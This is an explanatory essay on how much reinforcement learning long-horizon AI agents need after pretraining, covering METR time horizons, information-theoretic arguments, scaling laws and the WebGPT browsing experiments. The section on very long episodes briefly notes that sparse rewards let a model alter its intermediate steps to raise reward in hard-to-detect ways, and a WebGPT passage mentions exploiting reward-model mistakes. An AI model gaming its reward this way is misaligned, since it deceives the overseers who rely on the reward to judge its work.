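# How much end-to-end reinforcement learning long-horizon agents need after unsupervised pretraining

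## The question and the terms it uses

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files or playing a game, with nobody correcting it along the way. Developers usually start from a model that has learned to predict text from a large part of the web, then train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Researchers disagree about how much of this further training an agent needs.

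Suppose a user asks a model which of the companies that bid for a city's first electric tramway was still trading in 1950. No single page has the answer, and finding it takes about 50 tool calls. A tool call is a request that the model writes and software carries out, such as searching, opening a page or querying a newspaper archive. The model must keep track of several company names and one or two mergers, and must notice when a lead is no longer useful. It has already been trained on much of the web. What further training does it need before it can do this alone?

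### The tramway agent and its training

Pretraining means training a model to predict the next piece of a large dataset, such as text or video. It is "unsupervised" because nobody labels the right answers; the data itself supplies them. At this stage the tramway agent learns English, what company registers are, and probably a fair amount about how people look things up, but it gets little practice in doing so itself. The boundary between pretraining and later agent training has blurred somewhat because developers have begun to mix records of agents at work into pretraining data, as Wolfe notes in *Agentic RL*, an overview of the field.

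Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions of people or another model. A developer might record a librarian working through 500 questions like the tramway one and train the model to produce the search the librarian made at each point. The method is close to that of pretraining, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes as behaviour cloning on web text. The difference is in the data, and good recordings are hard to get in quantity.

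In end-to-end reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts the whole question, from the first search to the final answer, and the developer trains every step of the attempt on a reward for the result. One complete attempt is an episode, also called a rollout or trajectory. The horizon is the length of the task, measured either in tool calls (50 in this example) or in the time a skilled person would need (perhaps an afternoon). One measure can increase without the other, so it matters which one an author means. As Zhang and colleagues formalise it, much of the earlier RL on chatbots had a horizon of one, because the episode ended once the model had given a single reply and received a score.

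An outcome reward depends only on the final result. The agent gets 1 if it names the right company and 0 if it does not. A dense reward gives partial credit, for example for each bidder the agent correctly identifies along the way. Wolfe reports that agent developers often combine the two.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a view of its environment. It runs each search, returns the result, and may summarise earlier steps when the record grows too long. A better harness can improve an agent without any training. The base model is the model before the training stage being discussed, so a model already trained by imitation can be the base model for RL. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. An agent that finds the tramway company only once in eight attempts counts as a success under pass@8, even though it is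 unreliable.

### What one update does

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the tramway question. A program scores each final answer by comparing it with the correct one, and two of the eight are right. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the actions in the two successful attempts become slightly more likely and the actions in the other six slightly less likely. The adjusted model makes new attempts, normally on many questions at once, and the cycle repeats. With an outcome reward alone, training reinforces a pointless search in a successful attempt as much as the search that found the answer. Such misplaced credit tends to cancel out only over many attempts.

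The algorithms differ mainly in how they judge whether an attempt did better than expected:

- REINFORCE weights the actions of an attempt by R − b, its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward to expect on that question; it is simple, but its estimates are noisy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far one update moves the model, and typically uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point.
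- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without a critic and compares each attempt with the others at the same question.

GRPO is the most common choice, according to Wolfe, but some developers have returned to PPO for long tasks. The developers of GLM-5.2 switched because their harness split very long attempts into pieces. Attempts at the same question then produced different numbers of pieces, of very uneven length, so comparisons within the group no longer worked well.

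### Four meanings of "how much"

A developer who reports using "a little" RL could mean any of four quantities. The first is the RL share, which is the compute or money spent on RL as a fraction of that spent on pretraining. It is the natural figure for comparing the budgets of large developers. The second is the number of episodes or updates. The third is the effect of RL, measured in points gained on a test. The fourth is the amount of information the rewards conveyed, which depends on the number of attempts and on how predictable their results were.

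An invented example shows how much these can differ. A developer has used a million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on pretraining and tries two RL runs on the resulting model. In run A, each question takes 5 tool calls, and the agent answers about half of the questions correctly. In run B, each question takes 50 tool calls, and the agent answers about 2% correctly. For simplicity, these success rates stay constant throughout each run, and compute is proportional to the number of tool calls.

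| Measure | Run A (5 calls) | Run B (50 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on RL | 10,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| RL share, by compute | 1% | 10% |
| Episodes and updates | 20,000 in 100 updates | 20,000 in 100 updates |
| Points gained on the same test | 20 | 4 |
| Information from rewards, at most | about 20,000 bits | about 2,800 bits |

The last row is calculated from the success rates. A right-or-wrong verdict carries one bit when both results are equally likely, but only about 0.14 bits when 98 attempts in 100 fail. Run B had ten times as much RL as run A measured by compute, the same amount measured by episodes, and about a seventh as much measured by information. Points gained are the least direct of the four measures because they depend on what the base model could already do and on who chose the test.

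### How long agents now work alone

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can complete is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

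The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly since then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists them as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the top of the graph at 16 hours after that update.

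The warning deserves to be taken seriously. Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Each doubling of the horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5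 hours.

A 16-hour horizon means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours. It describes the difficulty of the task, but is often misread as the time the agent works unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon at 80% success is much shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

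The figures are lower again for everyday work inside AI companies. Using data the companies published, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure himself for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap is probably due to how tasks are timed, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it can be far quicker. OpenAI's figures for November 2026, reported in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show its agents completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents over that period. Together, these figures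 suggest that agents complete about half of tidy, checkable tasks that would take a person a day or so, and rather less than half of real research tasks that would take a few hours.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but performance on tasks that call for judgement lags behind. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

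None of these measurements isolates the effect of RL, because larger base models, better harnesses and more RL arrived together. Marcus credits much of the recent gain to code interpreters, verification and harnesses.

### Two opposed expectations

On one view, pretraining supplies nearly everything and light RL suffices. The web contains many examples of people searching, programming, planning and correcting themselves, so the base model can already take each step that the tramway question requires. It still has to learn to take those steps in the right order and in the format the harness expects, and a modest number of rewarded attempts can teach it that. An experiment called ToRL, which Wolfe describes, is consistent with this view. Its developers applied RL directly to models that had received no training after pretraining, gave them a code interpreter, and rewarded correct answers to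 competition mathematics problems. The share of problems on which the model used code rose from 40% to 80% within 100 training steps, and a model with 7 billion parameters ended 14.7 percentage points more accurate than a baseline trained by imitation. The initial 40% also supports this view, because a prompt was enough to make the model use code on those problems. However, most of the runs allowed only one tool call per problem, far fewer than 50.

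The opposite view is that developers must use long tasks to train agents for long autonomous work, at great expense. Web text mostly preserves finished products, such as the article on the tramway company, and not the fifty searches behind it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, as one would expect if pretraining taught the steps but not how to sequence them. Findings from Epoch AI, a research institute, offer indirect support. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and RL is easy to apply. It found no such acceleration on a test without external tools, a set-up that developers had not focused on in RL, though it had too little data there to be confident.

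Large RL budgets have not always produced the leaps this second view might suggest. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that developers had scaled RL up greatly and that METR's horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before, but he saw no very large jumps. This could be because RL matters less than its advocates think or because developers had used most of their RL on short tasks, and the trend alone is not enough to tell which.

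If each of the 50 steps goes right with probability 0.95 and any error ruins the attempt, the agent succeeds about 8% of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Real agents can recover from some errors, so these estimates are too low. Someone who expects light RL to suffice will say that four points of reliability per step is a small improvement that short tasks can teach. Someone who expects heavy RL will answer that the errors that ruin long attempts, such as losing track of a merger from 30 calls ago, never come up in short ones. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether training on 5-call questions carries over to 50-call questions. If it does, the developer can stop at something like run A. Otherwise, the developer needs run B, and probably many more episodes than the invented 20,000.

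## Why longer tasks make reinforcement learning more expensive

The comparison of runs A and B fixed the success rates in advance, but in practice task length affects them too. With longer tasks, each episode also takes more time, one reward has to cover more actions, and the updates get noisier. These effects multiply, so the compute needed for training can grow much faster than task length.

### Longer episodes and idle chips

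Suppose each step takes ten seconds, including both the model's writing and the tool's reply. An episode of 5 steps then takes 50 seconds, and one of 300 steps takes 50 minutes. More chips let the developer run more episodes in parallel but don't shorten any one of them, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If every update has to wait for new episodes, 100 updates require about 83 minutes of waiting with the short episodes and about three and a half days with the long ones.

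The chips that update the model stand idle while long episodes finish. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by two leaders of the London RL company General Reasoning, describes two ways to keep them busier, both of which worsen the training signal. A developer can begin training on finished episodes while others are still running. Some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. In the speakers' experience, a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable, but episodes that took weeks could exceed that. A developer can also train a critic to predict how an unfinished episode will end and use the prediction in place of the result, but the critic's mistakes then enter the training.

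### How rare success becomes

Failed attempts can add far more to the expense of training. In a 300-step version of the earlier 50-step calculation, every step must go right, each with the same probability and independently of the others. The agent succeeds about 2 times in 10 million (0.95³⁰⁰) if that probability is 95%, and about once in 20 attempts if it is 99%.

| Chance per step | Success over 300 steps | Average attempts per success | Groups of eight attempts with both successes and failures |
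|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 in 10 million | 4.8 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 98% | 1 in 430 | 430 | 1 in 54 |
| 99% | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1 in 3 |
| 99.9% | 3 in 4 | 1.4 | 9 in 10 |

The last column matters for GRPO because if all eight attempts at a question fail, they all get the same reward and there is nothing to compare. With the 95% model, a developer would have to run about 600,000 groups to find one the model can learn from.

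Starting from the 99% model instead cuts the number of attempts per success by a factor of more than 200,000. A better starting model can therefore reduce the RL needed by orders of magnitude, and with a poor enough one, RL makes almost no progress. The improvement could also come from RL on shorter tasks instead of pretraining. Even the 95% model succeeds about 60% of the time on 10-step tasks, so RL on those would work from the start. If the reliability it gained there carried over, the model would succeed often enough on 300-step tasks for RL to work on them too.

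Like the 50-step estimates, these figures leave out recovery from errors. An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five mistakes has a fatal error rate of 1% per step, which puts it in the 99% row (ignoring the extra steps that repairs take). The assumption of equal difficulty also matters. If an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 90.1% reliable on the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes about 37% of the tasks.

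Partial credit can also reduce the number of attempts RL needs. If the developer rewards the agent for getting through the first 50 steps, the 95% model earns that reward about once in 13 attempts and can learn from it. Without intermediate rewards, there may be no successful attempts to reinforce. A training run of T1, a terminal agent for 300-turn tasks, failed with a binary reward.

### One reward for many actions

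Misplaced credit becomes a bigger problem in longer episodes. Suppose an agent makes many unrelated decisions and scores a point for each correct one, but training credits every decision with the total score. Changing one decision changes the total by at most a point, while luck on the other decisions adds variance in proportion to their number. With four times as many decisions, the developer therefore needs roughly four times as many attempts to see the effect of any one of them.

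This cost grows in proportion to task length, whereas the rarity of success shown in the table grows exponentially. Much of the disagreement about long-horizon RL is about which effect is larger, and that depends on how good the agent already is.

### Ord's argument about information per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured the problem by how much information a model can gain from each token it processes. A token is a word or part of a word.

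In pretraining, the model gets the correct next token as feedback at every position. With a typical vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, this provides at most about 16 bits of information per token. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of training, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole episode provides at most one bit. Ord took more than 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for the reasoning episodes of the time, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For agents on tasks like METR's, he guesses that an attempt might take a million tokens of output, in which case RL would provide about three million times less information per token than pretraining.

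Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* also points out that RL provides a fixed number of bits per episode, however many tokens the episode uses. In the 300-step example, the success-or-failure result provides only about 0.28 bits for the 99% model and about 0.000005 bits for the 95% model.

Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite this because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. He expects models to become very good at what developers train them on, but to gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

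He also acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and either method may fall short of its limit. Graded rewards can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since whether the agent completed its task is nearly always worth knowing but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is not.

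*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases its reply on that last concession. If information per token were what mattered, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should easily beat RL, because imitation gives a signal at every token. The essay reports that imitation does worse, and that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. Its explanation is that most of the information in pretraining goes toward predicting details unrelated to completing the task, whereas the single bit from an RL episode records whether the model completed it.

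As a rough analogy, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one strategy out of a million that a model already has, but far too few to specify a new one. The essay accepts this limit, arguing that RL works when the model needs only a small change and could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore increasingly add "mid-training" before RL, which is further pretraining on data that resembles the target tasks, so that some attempts succeed from the start.

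The essay is explicitly speculative and supports its claims about RL's efficiency with general experience rather than experiments. Still, its account fits the 300-step table, where RL needs little training if the model can almost do the task already and is close to impossible otherwise. The essay is less successful at answering the objection about task length. One relevant bit per episode may be plenty for ten actions but very little for ten thousand, because the bit doesn't indicate which action it concerns.

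### A constant handicap does not flatten the curve

Ord's ratio alone does not determine how RL will scale. Consider a graph of an agent's performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as a more efficient method at every level of performance, its curve is four factors of ten further to the right. The slope is the same at any given level of performance, so each further tenfold increase in compute produces the same improvement. The slope would become shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

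Further training may well bring smaller gains. An agent that already succeeds nearly every time learns little from another success, although harder tasks can restore a mix of successes and failures. An agent may also adapt to quirks of its training tasks that don't help elsewhere. The lengthening of episodes during training is harder to avoid. If episode length increases in proportion to the number of episodes already run, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many episodes. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of episodes, this halves the slope of performance against the logarithm of compute. A developer could avoid this loss by holding episode length fixed, but would give up training on longer tasks.

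This effect is real but modest compared with the one in Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which claims that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference achieves. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data behind that claim as thin.

### Measuring the effect of horizon

Experiments on this question have mostly used small agents trained from scratch. The most direct test is *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023). In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points but not much more to reach 15 or 20, so the score rises unevenly with training. The paper therefore replaces the score with intrinsic performance, defined as the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same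 score.

On this measure, performance followed a regular law in three games from the Procgen benchmark, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and an artificial task:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N the number of model parameters and E the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are constants fitted to each case. The formula implies that the best model size for a given compute budget grows as a power of that budget. The exponent determines how fast it grows, and the coefficient determines how much compute a model of a given size requires.

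The artificial task isolates the effect of horizon. The agent names a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of images, and immediately gets 1 point if it is right. The digits are independent, so an ideal training procedure would credit each point to the latest answer alone. Hilton and colleagues deliberately made the procedure worse by spreading credit over earlier answers too, across a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256. Raising h made credit harder to assign without changing the task.

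They derived that the variance of the updates should be approximately Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2), where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π scales the noise from misplaced credit, which vanishes when h is 1. For large h, the variance is roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. A developer can offset extra variance by averaging over more examples, so the number of interactions needed should follow the same pattern. The number needed to reach 99% accuracy largely did, though the fit was poorer at short horizons and for larger models.

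Horizon therefore mostly changed the coefficient rather than the exponent. With a longer horizon, models of each size needed more compute to train, but the best model size still grew with the compute budget at about the same rate. The measured curves got somewhat shallower at long horizons, which the paper attributes to undertrained larger models. Differences between environments were much bigger. A model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST with a horizon of 1, even though the exponents were similar.

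This is good evidence about noise from misplaced credit, but it doesn't show how the rarity of success affects training, because the digit-reading agent receives rewards constantly at every horizon and never has to find a successful sequence of 300 steps by luck. Hilton and colleagues say they did not analyse exploration, and they expect pretrained models to need less experience than theirs did.

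It is uncertain whether such laws hold for RL in general. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to small agents in StarPilot and the survival game Craftax, then checked the predictions on larger runs. It measured performance by Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players, instead of game score. The ratings were calculated from which agent scored higher in the same game. At 100 times the largest budget used for fitting, the predicted ratings implied win rates about 11 percentage points too high. The resulting Craftax agent reached 54.0% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 20.6%, but used over 30 times as much game data.

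The Google DeepMind team nevertheless argues that scaling laws do not hold for arbitrary RL environments, based on a result in Craftax. A larger model outperformed a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations of training compute, did worse at three times that amount, and did better again at 10¹⁵. The team conjectures that agents first learn to fight enemies, then stop fighting once they learn to enter a dungeon. Dropping the old skill would free capacity in the model, so a larger one would temporarily have no advantage. Models trained to predict text can rarely abandon what they have learned in this way.

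One reversal, in one game with one algorithm, is weak evidence for a general conclusion, particularly when the fitted law predicted well at larger budgets. The reversal is a better reason to distrust extrapolations from a short stretch of training. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the horizon, so their result doesn't conflict with the MNIST finding.

### Horizon as a multiplier in forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* used the human brain to estimate how many parameters a transformative model would need, and scaling laws to estimate the compute to train it. In the report, the amount of training data needed grows in proportion to the "effective horizon length", which depends on how long feedback takes to arrive and how sparse and noisy it is. For a model of fixed size, a thousandfold longer effective horizon means a thousand times as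 much data and so about a thousand times as much compute.

Hilton and colleagues found support for this, but in their task the data requirement was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to horizon. The total therefore grows in proportion to horizon only once the fixed amount is negligible, and they were unsure whether that ever happens in realistic tasks.

Developers have since avoided much of the multiplication by using long episodes only in the RL stage, after pretraining. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon grew 1,440-fold from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. If effective horizon had grown in proportion to task length and applied to all of training, that alone would have multiplied the data required by 1,440. This probably did not happen, but effective horizon and task length are different quantities, and companies do not publish enough to be sure.

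The multiplier still applies to the RL stage. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a developer can easily afford a tenfold increase, but a hundredfold increase would make RL as expensive as pretraining.

### A proof that length alone need not matter

One theorem seems to contradict all this. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved that the number of episodes an agent needs can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the horizon, which only doubles when the horizon goes from 300 steps to 90,000. An earlier conjecture held that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to the horizon, as it did for every method then known.

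The theorem concerns tabular problems, in which the agent can list every possible state and action, and in which the total reward of an episode is at most 1. The proof constructs a finite set of strategies guaranteed to contain a nearly optimal one, then shows how to evaluate them all without trying each separately. Whenever the agent takes an action in some state, it stores what happened. It can later combine these results to simulate how a different strategy would have fared, and it collects new episodes only where the stored results are insufficient. The calculation in the 300-step table doesn't apply here because the agent can learn what each action does and then work out the right sequence, without first having to complete that sequence by luck.

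The result does not carry over directly to language models. Wang and colleagues' bound grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by at least 32. A language model's state is all the text in its context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 10,000 tokens, and every further step adds more. A longer horizon therefore adds so many states that their effect on the bound far outweighs the benefit of its logarithmic dependence on the horizon. The agent also almost never returns to exactly the same text, so it can rarely reuse stored results. The theorem limits only the number of episodes, and longer episodes still take more compute to run.

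A long task may not be hard to learn if it has few distinct situations. A pretrained model that recognises two different search pages as the same kind of situation effectively has fewer situations to learn about, which is probably part of why RL on top of pretraining works as well as it does.

### Rewards at the end of very long episodes

Nathan Lambert notes in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that training on mathematics and code used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. He writes that proposals for the next generation of training imply 1 million to 100 million tokens per answer, with many tool calls in each episode and perhaps hours or days before any reward.

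The case for end-to-end RL on long tasks rests largely on precedent. Researchers once thought that models would need rewards for each intermediate step to learn long mathematical reasoning, but simple rewards for the final answer worked better. The same could happen with longer tasks if algorithms can assign credit across millions of tokens and can train on attempts from outdated versions of the model. RL is also easier to spread over several data centres than pretraining, because the chips that generate attempts need to exchange data less often.

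Lambert is slightly pessimistic about end-to-end RL for long tasks. He observes that RL normally needs many tries at similar problems, often in fast simulators running in parallel, which isn't possible when each try is a week-long laboratory experiment. Sparse rewards also leave more room for the model to change its intermediate steps in ways that raise the reward and are hard to detect. He compares the problem to complex robotics, where end-to-end RL is not the leading method.

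Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent, already seems to work over long horizons. OpenAI said it trained the agent on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same RL methods as its reasoning model o1. Lambert takes this to mean that RL made the model more reliable at the individual parts of a long task, and that prompting and longer running times enabled it to handle the whole task. If he is right, developers can get long-horizon behaviour without training on long-horizon rewards. But OpenAI's brief description is equally compatible with rewards for whole research tasks.

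More recent evidence suggests that agents that reliably complete the parts of a task can still fail at the whole. Taylor and Taylor describe KellyBench, a test in which agents build statistical models and bet on a simulated year of Premier League football. Starting with £100,000, every frontier model they report on lost money on average. Taylor and Taylor attribute the losses to training that concentrates on coding and other procedural work, where a task has few acceptable solutions and the agent rarely has to search for a strategy under uncertainty. General Reasoning, the company behind the test, supplies RL environments, so it has an interest in that explanation.

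## WebGPT: browsing learned mostly from demonstrations

In December 2021, OpenAI announced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that researched questions in a text-only web browser. It could take up to 100 browsing actions per question, at a time when most RL on language models had a horizon of one. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained it by imitation, then compared two ways of improving it. RL helped, but less than letting the imitation-trained agent make 64 attempts and keeping the best one.

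### How the browser worked

Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question is why people consider certain words "bad". A good answer is a paragraph or more, with references.

At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the visible part of the current page. It replied with one command, which could be to search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or save a quotation as a reference. Text that was not a valid command used up an action but had no effect.

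The harness then wrote a new summary and gave it to the model in a fresh context, so the model had no access to earlier details that the summary left out. This made long episodes easier to handle, because the model never had to process a growing record of its own work. Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop, ran out of actions or had saved enough text. The model then wrote its answer using only the question and the saved quotations.

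### Four training methods

Nakano and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. After pretraining, these models could read and summarise, but they had not learned the browser's commands.

Contractors answered about 6,000 questions in a graphical version of the browser, and the models learned the commands through behaviour cloning, by reproducing the contractors' actions. A demonstration took about 15 minutes, so the whole set took roughly 1,500 hours.

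The second method was to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by various versions of the agent. The team trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for evaluation. The model gives each answer a score, and a one-point difference means a predicted 73% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring answer. The labels were noisy, since two contractors agreed only 73% of the time.

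The third method was RL with PPO, starting from the cloned model. The agent browsed, answered and received the reward model's score at the end of the episode. The team also penalized the agent at each token for drifting from the cloned model, to discourage it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The fourth was best-of-n selection, also called rejection sampling. The agent makes n complete attempts at a question and returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. OpenAI researchers had already used this as a simple alternative to RL in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The method needs no training beyond the reward model, but answering a question takes n times as much compute. With n = 64, WebGPT could take up to 6,400 browsing actions on one question.

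### Fifteen extra answers per episode

After each full RL episode, the agent wrote 15 more answers from the same saved quotations, and each counted as a separate episode. Nakano and colleagues tried this because answering explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, even though it took far fewer steps.

If browsing takes 40 steps and answering takes one, 16 full episodes take 656 steps. One full episode and 15 answer-only episodes also produce 16 scored answers, but take only 56 steps. Answer-only episodes contain no searches, so only the answer gets credit or blame for the score. The team found that adding these episodes roughly doubled sample efficiency, so the agent needed about half as much experience for the same improvement. The extra answers taught the agent nothing about browsing, which probably limited the gain.

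As a result, 15 of every 16 episodes trained the agent only to write answers. WebGPT's RL was therefore a weaker test of learning to browse than you might expect from its limit of 100 actions.

### What each method gained

The table gives human judgements of the 175-billion-parameter model, with ties counted as half a win.

| Agent | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| RL, one attempt | Cloned model, one attempt | 58% |
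| Cloned model, best of 64 | Cloned model, one attempt | 68% |
| Cloned model, best of 64 | Answers by the demonstrators | 56% |
| Cloned model, best of 64 | Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

Best-of-n did not perform significantly better with the RL model than with the cloned model, so the team left RL out of its main evaluations.

The 56% result suggests that the system learned something from the comparisons that it could not learn from the demonstrations, since a perfect imitator should win only half the time. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that imitation alone might still exceed 50% if the model made fewer random errors than the people it copied. They consider the Reddit result less meaningful because the judges saw WebGPT's answers without citations and had to assess facts for themselves, and because people on ELI5 often want an original explanation rather than one already on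 the web.

RL's 58% win rate corresponds to a gain of about 0.32 points on the reward model's scale, compared with 0.75 for best-of-64. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend continued, matching the gain from RL would take two and a half doublings, or about 28,000 more demonstrations and 7,000 more hours of work. This estimate is rough because it extends the trend well beyond the data and mixes human judgements with model scores. Collecting the comparisons for the reward model also took about 3,600 hours.

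The gap between RL and imitation originally looked larger, but Nakano and colleagues closed much of it just by tuning the number of passes over the demonstrations and the randomness of the model's output. A comparison with a poorly tuned imitation baseline can therefore make RL look much more useful than it is.

### Why selection did better than RL

Both methods used the same reward model, so a difference in objective can't explain the result. Nakano and colleagues suggest that having many attempts may help just because it uses more compute on each question. The web is also unpredictable. An agent with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and have the reward model judge the results afterward, while an RL agent with one attempt has to choose good searches in advance. These advantages require enough compute for 64 attempts, and Nakano and colleagues still found RL useful when compute per question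 was limited.

Another explanation in the WebGPT paper is that RL requires careful tuning and best-of-n does not. The paper also notes that the reward model had learned mainly from answers by cloned and best-of-n agents, so it may have been less reliable on the kinds of answers that RL produced.

RL may have added little to best-of-n because it makes a model's outputs less varied. If an RL agent's 64 attempts all begin with nearly the same search, the best one is less likely to be much better than the rest. Developers can design RL for use with selection. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares several such methods, including one that samples k answers and rewards only the best.

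DeepMind got a similar but more mixed result with GopherCite, which answers questions with a supporting quotation. GopherCite sends the question directly to Google, so it does not learn to browse. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) first trained the model to imitate its own answers that human raters had approved, then applied RL. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

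| Questions | Imitation, one answer | RL, one answer | Imitation with selection | RL with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short factual answers) | 50.4 | 60.9 | 80.0 (best of 64) | 74.8 (best of 64) |
| ELI5 | 36.4 | 46.3 | 57.9 (best of 64) | 66.9 (best of 16) |

Menick and colleagues suggest that RL did worse with selection on Natural Questions because RL training had reduced the variety of answers and focused more on ELI5. Each test used only about 120 questions, and the confidence intervals for the two selection methods overlap in both rows. Still, RL was ahead on ELI5 at every number of attempts they tried. WebGPT may therefore have failed to benefit from combining RL with selection because of its particular training run.

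### How far selection can replace RL

Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how much a method has changed a model. It compares the probabilities the new and old models give to outputs. If training restricted a model to the best 1 in 20 of its former outputs, the divergence would be ln 20, or about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

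Best-of-64 therefore has a divergence of about 3.2 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that RL could typically reach about 10 nats before results got worse, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 attempts per question to reach the same divergence. RL uses the compute for this change only once, during training.

Divergence is a poor way to compare RL with best-of-64, because RL can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward. WebGPT's RL run reached a divergence of about 12 nats and still gained less than best-of-64.

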